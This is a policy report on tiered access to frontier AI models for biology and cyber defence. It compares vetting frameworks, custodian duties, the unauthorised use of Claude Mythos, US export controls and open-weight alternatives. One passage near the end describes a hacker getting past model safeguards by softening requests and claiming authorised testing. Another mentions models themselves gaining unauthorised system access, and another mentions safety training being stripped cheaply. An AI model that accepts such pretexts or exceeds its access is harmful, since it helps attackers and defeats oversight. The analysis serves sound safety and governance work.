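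The plan would leave most biological data open. It would also apply only to new data, so attackers could still use sequences and experiments that are already published. Its value would grow as new experiments produce larger and more informative datasets.

Scientists already accept similar limits on data about people, such as the health records in the US All of Us research programme. But delays matter more with pathogen data, because researchers in many countries may need new results within days during an outbreak. The paper acknowledges this conflict. A repository could reduce delays by approving researchers in advance, although it couldn't predict everyone who would need the data.

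The data levels would also need something like the NTI framework to control the models that approved researchers train on restricted data. One person interviewed for the NTI framework described biological AI tools as a condensed form of their training data. If a scientist trained a model on BDL-4 data and then published the weights, anyone could use much of what the model had learned from that data.

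### CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, is trying to combine controls on data and tools in its Pandemic Preparedness Engine, a system it has only begun to build. CEPI wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. The Engine would use AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks, to help with work from tracking pathogens to preparing applications for regulators.

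Carter and Olsen explain in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine* that CEPI will set access tiers according to the dual-use risk of each dataset or tool, with stricter checks on users as the risk rises. Users could include researchers, health officials, vaccine manufacturers, and suppliers of data and software. A health official might need outbreak forecasts but not the tool that designs viral proteins, and tiers would let CEPI provide the forecasts without the tool.

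The same system will protect information that is sensitive for other reasons, such as patients' genomes, clinical records and companies' private designs. Covering both privacy and biosecurity in one contract could save effort. But CEPI will need to record both risks for each item instead of giving it a single sensitivity score, because a hospital's patient records may be useless to someone designing a weapon, and a virus dataset may contain nothing private.

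CEPI wants responsible users anywhere in the world to qualify for access under clear and objective criteria that it sets in advance. Participants at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026 stressed that decisions about who is trustworthy should depend on local context, and that a representative and transparent body should oversee them.

These aims are hard to combine. A rule that every laboratory must have a biosafety committee would be easy to apply but could exclude a competent public health laboratory in a country where such committees are rare. Judging each case separately would be fairer to that laboratory but slower, which is a problem because CEPI is building the engine for emergencies. CEPI could avoid some of the delay by accepting several kinds of evidence and approving laboratories before an outbreak.

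CEPI is also working with RAND to identify ways people could misuse the engine, and it may add an AI agent that watches for suspicious activity. Planning early lets CEPI write access conditions into its agreements with data suppliers and software developers. Adding them would be much harder after hundreds of partners had joined on other terms.

CEPI's plan has no users yet, so it is untested. Sarah Carter co-wrote both the plan and the NTI framework, and the philanthropy Sentinel Bio backs both projects, so their similarity is not independent support for either.

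### OpenAI's two routes

OpenAI already has customers for its biology programmes. Only organisations and laboratories can apply through either of its biology routes, whereas its cyber programme accepts individuals for some types of access.

The first route gives vetted organisations access to OpenAI's general-purpose "mainline" models for biology. According to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and their research must fit their institution's mission. OpenAI may approve a broad range of uses, including vaccine and drug development, genome analysis, public health work and supervised teaching. Under the contract, a named lead must oversee access, and the customer must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund.

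The second route leads to GPT-Rosalind, a series of models for more advanced biology. OpenAI launched it in April 2026 for US business customers and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). An applicant must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have good internal oversight, and restrict the model to approved users on secure systems. Governments have a separate route for approved work in areas such as biodefence and public health.

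OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers:

| | Rosalind Discovery | Rosalind Research |
|---|---|---|
| Intended work | Everyday tasks, such as analysing data, interpreting protocols and planning experiments | Frontier biology |
| Models | A version of GPT-Rosalind-5.5 with its own safeguards | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and, for a limited set of organisations, GPT-Rosalind-6 |
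| Monitoring | Stricter | Less strict |

Moving from Discovery to Research requires another review. OpenAI monitors the lower tier more strictly, which makes sense if it has vetted those customers less thoroughly.

This programme relies heavily on vetting users. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that the company trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and calls trusted access the "primary safeguard". The model should still refuse requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI monitors use and can withdraw access, but when it released the model in June it had no automated system to block dangerous answers as the model wrote them. An impostor who passed the vetting could therefore receive harmful advice before anyone reviewed it.

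The next model takes a different approach. GPT-Rosalind-6, released on 30 October, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, a general model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who may use it. The company tested three models on questions about hazardous biology:

| Model | Questions refused |
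|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | 9.4% |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | 1.8% |

GPT-Rosalind-6 answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.3% for GPT-6 Astra. Since the two share weights, most of that gap probably comes from refusals, not knowledge. GPT-Rosalind-6 is also better at science than its predecessor. Its score in medicinal chemistry rose from 28.9% to 49.6%. But researchers who switch to it may get more refusals.

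If Haddad's institute applied, an authorised member would submit the request, and a verified owner or administrator would accept the terms. Someone would then have to give Haddad permission to use the model. OpenAI warns that switching the model off in one of a user's roles doesn't remove access if another role still allows it, so an institute applying least privilege has to check all of each user's roles.

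Haddad could use the model only for the institute's internal work. Infobae reports that a qualified person must also review GPT-Rosalind-6's results before they inform experiments, publications or important decisions. This review should catch some scientific errors, and a reviewer might notice a dangerous project, but OpenAI can't easily confirm that it happened.

Since October, OpenAI has sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind for laboratories at US universities, which have their own application route (OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*). The professor in charge of each laboratory applies and manages its members' access. The plan doesn't let laboratories connect their own software to the model through OpenAI's programming interface.

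Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*, reported that CEPI was using GPT-Rosalind to speed up vaccine development, including for an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. CEPI can therefore learn what such a programme is like for a customer while it designs its own.

### How the five designs compare

| Design | What it controls | Who validates users | Has anyone tried it? |
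|---|---|---|---|
| NTI framework | The model, as a download or a hosted service | The developer or a shared platform | Parts of it; many organisations already use similar checks |
| Know Your Scientist | A hosted model and its answers | The researcher's institution; the host chooses which institutions to trust | No |
| Biosecurity Data Levels | Training data | Not settled; governments would set the rules | No, but similar controls exist for health data |
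| CEPI's engine | Data and tools | CEPI, under governance that is still in development | No; CEPI has only begun to build it |
| OpenAI's biology access | Hosted models and how readily they refuse | OpenAI vets the organisation, which then selects its users | Yes, with paying customers since 2026 |

OpenAI's programme shows that research organisations will accept vetting to get a more useful model. As with the cyber programmes, there are no public figures on how much misuse the vetting prevents. A university group would need its own servers and reviewers to copy the programme. For such groups, the most useful next step is probably the kind of shared platform that Carter and Butchello want funders to support.

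## Who should be accountable for access, and for what?

A shared platform could check applicants for many small laboratories, but someone would still have to answer for the people it admitted. That custodian could be on the developer's staff, at the customer, in an independent body or in a government office:

| Custodian | What it can see | What it can stop | What might bias it |
|---|---|---|---|
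| Developer's staff | Requests from every customer, unless the customer is exempt from storage | Any account, at once | Revenue, and reluctance to admit a failure |
| Named person at the customer | Who joins, leaves or changes jobs, and what each project needs | Access for the customer's own people | Pressure to finish the work and keep the employer's access |
| Independent body | Whatever records the companies provide | Usually nothing, unless a contract or law gives it power | Fees from the companies it reviews |
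| Government office | Criminal and intelligence records, but not routine requests | One customer's access or a whole model, by legal order | Politics, and its own wish to use the model |

Access needs a custodian at both the developer and the user's institution, because each has information the other lacks. The developer can notice twenty accounts at different companies sending near-identical prompts, while the institute that employed Haddad, the vaccine researcher, will know that she resigned yesterday.

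Someone who sees a problem also needs a duty to act on it. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office pointed out that an OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised communication by the company's models in late May, but nobody had escalated it as significant. That case involved models acting on their own, but a suspicious user account could also stay open if nobody escalated it. Casar's office asked Anthropic when its staff must tell company leaders and the government about an incident.

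A government can act faster and more broadly than anyone else, as the US government did on 12 June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21pm, covered even Anthropic's own foreign staff, and gave no specific details of the security concern. An article posted by Rep. Liccardo's office noted that the government had offered no official explanation. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including the security firm Dragos, kept their access to the preview version, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access.

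The government also had its own interests. The National Security Agency already had access to Mythos in April and the Treasury was seeking it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). At the time, Anthropic was suing the Defense Department for blacklisting it. This doesn't show that politics drove the June order, but outsiders can't rule that out without published reasons.

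### What current terms ask of customers

OpenAI's terms for biology research put most of the duties on the customer. The applicant ticks a box to confirm that it has ways to report misconduct, basic controls on insider risk, and a named lead. The controls could include periodic access reviews, background checks and separation of duties for privileged roles. The lead must watch for insider threats and monitor who uses the programme.

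OpenAI's terms require the customer to notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected or actual unauthorised access, misuse or breach of the terms. The deadline is strict, but it applies only once someone suspects a problem. The 2026 US policy on dangerous biological research also gives scientists 24 hours to report, but it requires them to stop work immediately, whereas OpenAI's terms leave suspension to OpenAI.

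They also include an indemnity. If someone uses the approved credentials in violation of the terms and a third party makes OpenAI pay for the harm, the customer organisation, not the lead, must cover the cost. The clause has no exception for stolen credentials, but it exempts government bodies that can't legally agree to it.

Together, these terms give a customer a reason not to report unauthorized access. Suppose the lead at Haddad's institute finds that a former colleague's login was active last night. If she reports it, OpenAI can suspend the whole institute without a refund, and her report could later support a claim for indemnity. If she says nothing, the institute has broken the contract, but OpenAI may never find out. OpenAI could reduce this problem by promising leniency for prompt, honest reports. US prosecutors declined to charge the NASA contractor USRA after it reported an employee's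 illegal exports within days of his confession.

Anthropic's cyber programme relies on the customer's administrators to assign access. They assign it by role on Enterprise plans and by workspace on Claude Console, where a workspace is a separate area of the account. Red Team Access allows up to 75 users and Specialized Access up to 25, all from the team named in the application. Defense Access has no default limit, and on a Team plan it applies to every user, so administrators there can't apply least privilege.

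On Claude Console, every administrator takes up a seat, even one who never tests anything. A company with 20 testers and five administrators would fill all 25 Specialized Access seats. If it appointed a sixth administrator, every workspace would lose access until the company was back within the limit. Companies therefore have a strong reason to appoint few administrators, but without a spare one, there may be nobody to remove a departing tester when the others are away.

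Some approvals need other people too. In-house red teams must name their leader and confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. For services to outside customers, a company officer must sign off. The officer is senior enough to turn down a sale but may not know who logs in each day, while the administrator can see the user list but may not be able to overrule a manager. The Responsible Official at a pathogen laboratory has the authority and is also on site.

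### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the restricted model regularly. They gained access on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. The report relied on documents and an unnamed person who feared reprisal. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* said the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and described the forum as a Discord channel for people seeking information about unreleased AI models.

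One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group reportedly combined this person's login with information leaked from another company to work out where Mythos was hosted. The Insider's Russian-language article *Anthropic расследует утечку доступа к своей закрытой сверхмощной ИИ-модели*, which relayed the BBC's reporting, added that the person had permission to work with Anthropic models. It quoted Raluca Saceanu, the head of a security company, who thought this was probably a misuse of access rather than a conventional hack. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the permission covered Mythos.

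The group had access for at least two weeks. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that they could still use the model when Bloomberg published its story, and the coverage gives no end date. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) reported that members used it for tasks such as building simple websites. They reportedly avoided offensive security work to escape notice. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could access other unreleased Anthropic models.

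Anthropic confirmed much less than this, telling reporters that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reported that the company had detected no breach beyond those systems. Anthropic's wording suggests that it learned of the access from the press, but the company didn't say so. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* reported that the vendor's identity wasn't public and the full scope of the access remained unclear.

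Little more seems to have come out about the incident since. When Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing in June, it made each meet security requirements before getting access, according to MLex's *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries* (2026). It is unclear whether this was a response to the events of April.

Some security professionals thought a leak was inevitable. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose 50 organisations each give a model to 75 people, and each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking access in a year:

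```
chance of at least one leak  =  1 − 0.999^(50 × 75)  =  about 98%
with 25 people at each       =  1 − 0.999^(50 × 25)  =  about 71%
```

The rate is invented, and the formula assumes that people act independently. Still, the result suggests that seat caps reduce the risk of a leak but don't make one unlikely, so custodians also need a way to discover leaks quickly.

### Which duty would have caught it?

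Stricter checks on Glasswing's members would not have helped, because the group got in through one of Anthropic's own contractors. Monitoring for dangerous requests would have caught little if the group was building websites. A 24-hour reporting rule would have had no effect until someone at the vendor became suspicious. A seat cap limits the number of accounts, but several people can share one login.

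The duty most likely to have caught the group is routinely comparing the accounts that use a model with the people approved to use it. This check works even when every prompt is harmless, and Anthropic could have done it on 7 April, when the list of approved organisations was short. A custodian there would have checked which accounts had reached Mythos and questioned any that weren't on the list.

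If the contractor was on the list, the comparison would have shown nothing wrong. Someone would then have had to notice that the login was being used from several places, or for work unrelated to the evaluation. The vendor was better placed to recognise the unrelated work, because it knew what its employee was supposed to be testing. A named lead at the vendor, with the duties in OpenAI's biology terms, might have noticed within days, but a lead who reviewed access only every three months would probably have missed the whole two weeks.

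The published terms of both access programmes cover customers, but this group got in through a supplier. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) drew a similar lesson about vendors and contractors. A developer should hold its evaluators, contractors and employees to the same duties as the companies that pay for access.

The incident also weakens the case for relying on outside reviewers, who need access to do their job. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models, not human users, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* traces these to a misconfiguration in another company's evaluation environment and says Anthropic planned an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. An independent custodian should therefore work from access records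 where it can and use the restricted model only when a test requires it.

### Duties missing from the current terms

Regulated fields give a named official several powers and obligations that the AI companies' published rules lack:

| Duty or power | Regulated precedent | OpenAI's biology terms | Anthropic's cyber programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected authority to refuse | Empowered official for arms exports | None stated | None stated |
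| A deputy | Approved alternate for the Responsible Official | None required | None required |
| Inspection | Government visits to pathogen laboratories, sometimes without notice | OpenAI can demand more documents | Customers attest to their security; Anthropic can review access |
| Legal liability | Fines, or prison for export crimes | The customer indemnifies OpenAI | Removal from the programme |

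The most important omission is protection for a custodian who refuses access. Suppose a custodian at a testing firm wants to suspend a colleague's access because the login looks compromised, but a client's deadline is the next morning. The contract could give the custodian the final say and forbid the firm from punishing a decision made in good faith. OpenAI requires reporting channels, such as anonymous reporting, which protect people who raise concerns but don't give the custodian the power to suspend anyone's access.

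A deputy would cost little. Without one, a 24-hour deadline can pass while the lead is on a long flight. Anthropic could leave one backup administrator out of the seat count so that customers aren't penalised for appointing a deputy.

Inspection is more expensive, but it doesn't have to involve a visit. An independent reviewer could pick ten names from a customer's user list each year and ask for proof that those people still work there and need access. The reviewer could also check that the developer had compared its own staff and vendors with its approved list. Most of the duties now fall on customers. OpenAI's biology customers must report their failures to OpenAI, but the terms don't oblige OpenAI to tell them about its own. A developer should therefore name its own custodian, who reports to someone outside the sales team.

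### Should custodians be personally liable?

The case for personal liability is that penalties on a company may not influence the person who makes the decision. An indemnity is also worth only as much as the customer can pay. If someone used a six-person testing firm's account to shut down a hospital, the firm would probably go bankrupt long before it covered the damage. A custodian who could be fined or barred from the profession would have a strong reason to check the user list.

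However, liability might make custodians far too cautious. A custodian could lose her career for approving an attacker but would lose nothing by turning away a legitimate researcher. She would be wise to refuse every doubtful applicant, including scientists with unusual backgrounds or from institutions she didn't know. Large companies could buy insurance or pay someone to take the risk, but a small public health laboratory might find nobody willing to do the job, and would then go without the tools. Fear of punishment would give custodians another reason to hide a breach.

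Evidence from pathogen research offers some support for this worry. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues found that after the US tightened its rules in 2002, authors left the field at a higher rate and research became much more expensive. But their study measured the effect of all the rules together, so it can't show how much of the burden came from individuals' fear of prosecution.

A reasonable compromise is to reserve personal penalties for deliberate dishonesty, such as certifying that a former employee still works at the company or concealing a known breach. Such a rule would have made Jonathan Soong liable for fabricating evidence that he had checked his buyers, but it would not penalize an administrator who missed a stolen login and reported it the next morning. A custodian who was repeatedly careless could still lose her position, and her employer could lose its access.

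Developers could write most of this into their contracts now, including the protection for honest mistakes. Fines and prison sentences require legislation. Soong pleaded guilty to breaking existing export law, but that law may not cover a custodian who lets an outsider use a hosted AI model without sending any software abroad.

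## Who decides who gets access, and who is left out?

Someone has to decide who is eligible for access before a custodian can approve anyone. In cybersecurity, AI developers have made most of these decisions, and the US government has taken a larger part since June 2026. Strict rules can leave the people who protect a hospital with weaker tools than the criminals they face, but loose rules help those criminals too.

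### Three ways to favour defenders

Differential access is a strategy of releasing AI so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. It has three forms, which become stricter as the model's capabilities become more dangerous:

| Approach | When it fits | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk capabilities, such as those that open models already match | Anyone, with extra help for important defenders | Attackers can use the model too |
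| Manage access | Medium-risk capabilities | Defenders who pass checks, starting with those whose work protects others | Checks cost money and slow adoption |
| Deny by default | The highest-risk capabilities, such as attack skills that few states have | A few selected defenders | Most defenders go without |

Even the strictest approach should give defenders some benefit. For example, a government could run the model and use it to test a power company's network. The company would learn its network's weaknesses without having access to the model.

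A developer choosing an approach considers how dangerous the model is, how much society depends on each defender, and how securely that defender could use the model. The last two can conflict. People depend on a rural hospital, but it may have no security staff, so a rule that admits only well-protected organisations would exclude it.

### OpenAI and Anthropic: from dispute to similar tiers

In April 2026, OpenAI argued for wide access and Anthropic for narrow access. Gold reported in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* that OpenAI was opening its programme to vetted US government bodies, from federal agencies to local offices. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said the company shouldn't be the only judge of who gets its tools, and that defence shouldn't be just for "the Fortune 50". Anthropic wanted a slower release because it expected attackers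 to have similar capabilities soon, warning in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

OpenAI's position depends on criteria that can separate defenders from attackers, which an identity check can only partly do. Anthropic's position depends on a small group repairing enough software in time, and Anthropic conceded in October that this had not yet happened.

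The companies' access policies were also more similar than they sounded. OpenAI thought its safeguards were good enough for a broad release of its general models, but it limited the more permissive GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that by 9 June both companies were offering the public a filtered model and vetted users a less restricted one. Since October their tiers have looked much alike. Individuals can apply for the lowest tier at either company, but the tiers for simulated attacks are almost entirely for organisations. Axios noted that selective access also lets the companies make money from models they consider too risky to sell to everyone. This gives outsiders a reason to want a say in who gets access, because the customers who can pay the most may not be the defenders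 who need the most help.

An early invitation can also have lasting value. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Newcomers to Anthropic's highest tier have to prove that they qualify. Glasswing's members entered it in October without reapproval for the models they already used, Help Net Security reported.

### A proposal for industry-wide tiers

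*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would take these decisions away from developers. National AI safety institutes or an international standards body would set three tiers for the whole industry:

1. **AI for Learning:** anyone may use these deliberately limited models, even anonymously, and developers may publish the weights.
2. **AI for Exploration:** researchers and businesses get stronger models, with registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises.
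3. **Full-Scale Frontier AI:** vetted organisations use the strongest models for approved purposes, and the developer keeps the weights and logs all use.

The regulator would rate each system from 1 to 3 on its capability (*C*), its autonomy (*A*), the possible consequences in its field (*D*), and its declared use and demonstrated safety (*S*). The highest rating determines the tier:

```
T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)
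```

A program that teaches protein design might rate 2 for capability, 1 for autonomy, 3 for its field and 1 for use and safety. Its highest rating would put it in tier 3, despite its educational purpose. This rule stops developers from avoiding controls by calling a dangerous tool educational, but one overcautious rating could keep students from using a useful tool.

The main argument for the tiers is that nobody can monitor or correct published weights. The paper cites an experiment that removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for under $200 of computing. Tests of the original model therefore reveal little about the copies people will use. This is a good argument against publishing the most dangerous weights, but it doesn't show that three tiers, or these four ratings, are the right way to sort everything else.

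The proposal contains no trial. Its graph of how access should narrow as capability rises is illustrative and "not measured". The proposal doesn't give a score that separates tier 2 from tier 3, but it suggests reusing the thresholds that developers and regulators already have.

The paper also leaves the status of filtered models unclear. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5. If a regulator rated the weights, the public would probably lose Fable 5. If it rated the filtered service, it would have to decide how far to trust the filters. The paper does acknowledge that its tiers would put capability in fewer hands and would need international cooperation.

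### Who is left out under the current rules

Small companies have trouble with both the evidence required and the legal risk. Anthropic accepts alternative evidence from small testing firms, but a company that wants Red Team Access for its own staff must document its security programme. It can use the cybersecurity section of its annual report, an ISO 27001 certificate, a SOC 2 Type II audit report, or a paid bug bounty programme (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) that has run for at least a year. Operators of critical infrastructure can instead use a security obligation in their sector. A 20-person software company may have none of these and would then have to hire an approved testing firm.

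The terms for cyber customers in OpenAI's application form for Lithuania, *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, include an indemnity like the one in its biology terms, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. A large claim might put a small firm out of business, though a bank could probably absorb it.

Independent researchers can't get Anthropic's Red Team Access, whatever their skill. Help Net Security reported that even for Defense Access, Anthropic looks for individuals with a record of reporting vulnerabilities, which beginners don't have. Researchers who use Claude through another company's product may have fewer options. In the forum thread *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a user of the coding app Cursor learned that, within Cursor, Anthropic's programme was open to enterprise teams but not to people on individual plans.

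OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and stricter login settings, which it doesn't offer on accounts that an employer manages. A researcher with only a work account must therefore open a personal one or persuade the employer to apply.

Open-source maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, can get help without vetting. By April, OpenAI's free scans had reached more than 1,000 projects, and Anthropic launched its own in October. Glasswing's partners may also share their findings with maintainers, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. But maintainers still have to check each reported flaw and approve a repair, so more scanning can create more unpaid work for volunteers.

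Location can rule out an applicant too. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and some applicants in countries it lists as supported have been unable to pass the identity check. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi, a certified bug bounty hunter who works with a Saudi programme, described about ten failed attempts with a national ID and a passport. In the same thread, a South Korean applicant reported more than 100 failed attempts to photograph a national ID. After that, the system rejected the applicant before any document check could start, so a new electronic passport didn't help.

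These are the applicants' own accounts, and they don't show that nationality was the cause. Another user had trouble on Windows and Android but succeeded on an iPhone. Still, software that can't read a valid ID excludes an honest applicant just as a rule against that ID would, unless a person can review the case.

Professional certificates raise a similar problem. Anthropic's examples for testing firms include CHECK, a British government scheme, and FedRAMP 3PAO, a US accreditation. The list isn't exhaustive, but a firm with only another country's certificate can't tell in advance whether Anthropic will accept it. A CVE credit would avoid this problem, because researchers in any country can earn one. CEPI will face the same problem, because it wants its biology system to be open to responsible users worldwide.

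### Remedies, reasons and appeals

The companies already offer several remedies, but most of them help with cost or with access to the lowest tier:

| Remedy | What the companies offer | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers for individuals | Daybreak Blue and Defense Access | Independent researchers who need to simulate attacks |
| Credits | Up to $100 million from Anthropic for Glasswing | Credits don't make anyone eligible |
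| Free scans | Both companies scan open-source projects | Maintainers need time to make repairs |
| Manual review | Anthropic examines Specialized Access applications in depth; OpenAI's support staff can't override an identity decision | Honest people whom the software rejects |
| Another attempt | After seven days at Anthropic; at OpenAI, only if the system offers one | The same fault may recur |
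| Reasons for refusal | Neither company promises them | Applicants may not know what to correct |

In April, OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria", but a rejected applicant can't find out which one they failed. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user reported that Anthropic's programme had verified them instantly while OpenAI's refused them. The two companies may have different rules, but the user couldn't tell whether they had been refused because of a rule or a software fault.

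Telling rejected applicants exactly why they failed could teach attackers how to pass, but broad reasons, such as "we couldn't read your document" or "we don't serve your region", would reveal very little and would save honest applicants many useless attempts.

An appeal would help when the reason for a refusal is wrong. Anthropic mentions appeals in its general rules on identity checks, but in the rules of its cyber programme it tells rejected applicants only that they can reapply. A developer could keep a refusal in force during the appeal, as the US programme for dangerous pathogens does.

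Both companies also reserve "sole discretion" over approved customers. OpenAI's cyber terms let it suspend or end access whenever it considers this necessary to protect its services or business. Anthropic can limit or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies. Anthropic's wording is narrower, but each company judges for itself whether its decision is justified.

### The US government's part

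Anthropic reviews every application for its highest tier "in collaboration with the US government". It doesn't specify which agency takes part or who makes the final decision if Anthropic and the agency disagree. Testers at a power company outside the US therefore can't tell whether the US government could veto their application.

The government's general policy is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process:

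1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses secret tests of cyber capability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. That could help defenders left out of the companies' programmes, but the order provides no new money for it.

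The order doesn't define "trusted partner". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody can properly assess whether an organisation is eligible, and that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and applies it. It proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does, and that federally funded research centres check the assessments. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Rep. Don Beyer complained the order was too weak.

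Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which showed that it could act without any voluntary process. Cyber Security News (2026) pointed out that the shutdown left defenders of critical infrastructure without their strongest tools.

On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return only to US organisations on a list it had approved. The list included more than 100 organisations, according to a Semafor report cited in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed blocked because the government was still wary of making the technology widely available, Fortune (2026) reported. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

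### Is this licensing in practice?

A licensing system requires a developer to get permission before release. The main evidence that the United States now has one in practice comes from events in June. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quoted a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that exporting the two models no longer required a licence, which implies that it previously did. Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on releases of future models and to report malicious activity.

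Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

Even the voluntary process may be hard to refuse. TechTarget (2026) questioned whether a company that wants federal contracts could really decline. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but noted how much machinery it creates for reviewing models before release.

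The order expressly rules out any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) agrees that the order stops short of licensing, and warns of gaps if major developers do not take part. The export controls were a separate measure against two particular models, and the government lifted them in less than three weeks.

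This reply is correct about the order, but developers are still under pressure. A company that has watched the government shut down a rival's best models has a strong reason to ask for approval first. However, what the government used was closer to an unpredictable veto than to licensing. A licence applicant normally gets published criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal, and there is no public sign that Anthropic had any of these in June.

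Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases, but wants a law that makes the process transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no developer could release a frontier model. The controls also made nationality a condition of access. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advises companies to consider whether they need to check the nationality of their AI users.

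### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act regulates developers more than access. For example, it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* observes that such rules set requirements for developers as capability rises but do little to determine who may have access to that capability. A European security firm that OpenAI or Anthropic turns away therefore has little in the Act to rely on.

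The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, may let individuals challenge an automatic refusal. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it allows such decisions under a contract or with the person's consent, the person can ask for human review and contest the result. An independent researcher whose income depends on AI tools could argue that being refused access is significant enough, though the argument might not succeed. Companies can't use it because the right belongs only to people.

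## Do access limits hold when comparable models are openly available?

A security firm that OpenAI or Anthropic turns away can download an open-weight model instead, and so can a criminal. Nobody checks who they are, logs their requests or closes their account. If the downloaded model is about as capable, access limits on the hosted one mostly inconvenience people who follow the rules.

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to secure computer systems instead, and to prepare for everyone having a model as strong as Mythos 5 on their desk. One of his examples is a hacker in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker gave vague instructions, and the models found exposed services and wrote the exploits. Both models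 were hosted and had safeguards, but they flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Each time, the hacker toned down the request and said the work was authorised. Uren thinks an open model such as Qwen 3.6 could now do the same job.

The hacker succeeded by claiming to be an authorised tester, which is what access tiers are meant to verify. But a check at Anthropic or OpenAI would have stopped him only if he had no good alternative, so the value of such checks depends on how far open models lag behind those companies' models.

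### The size of the lead

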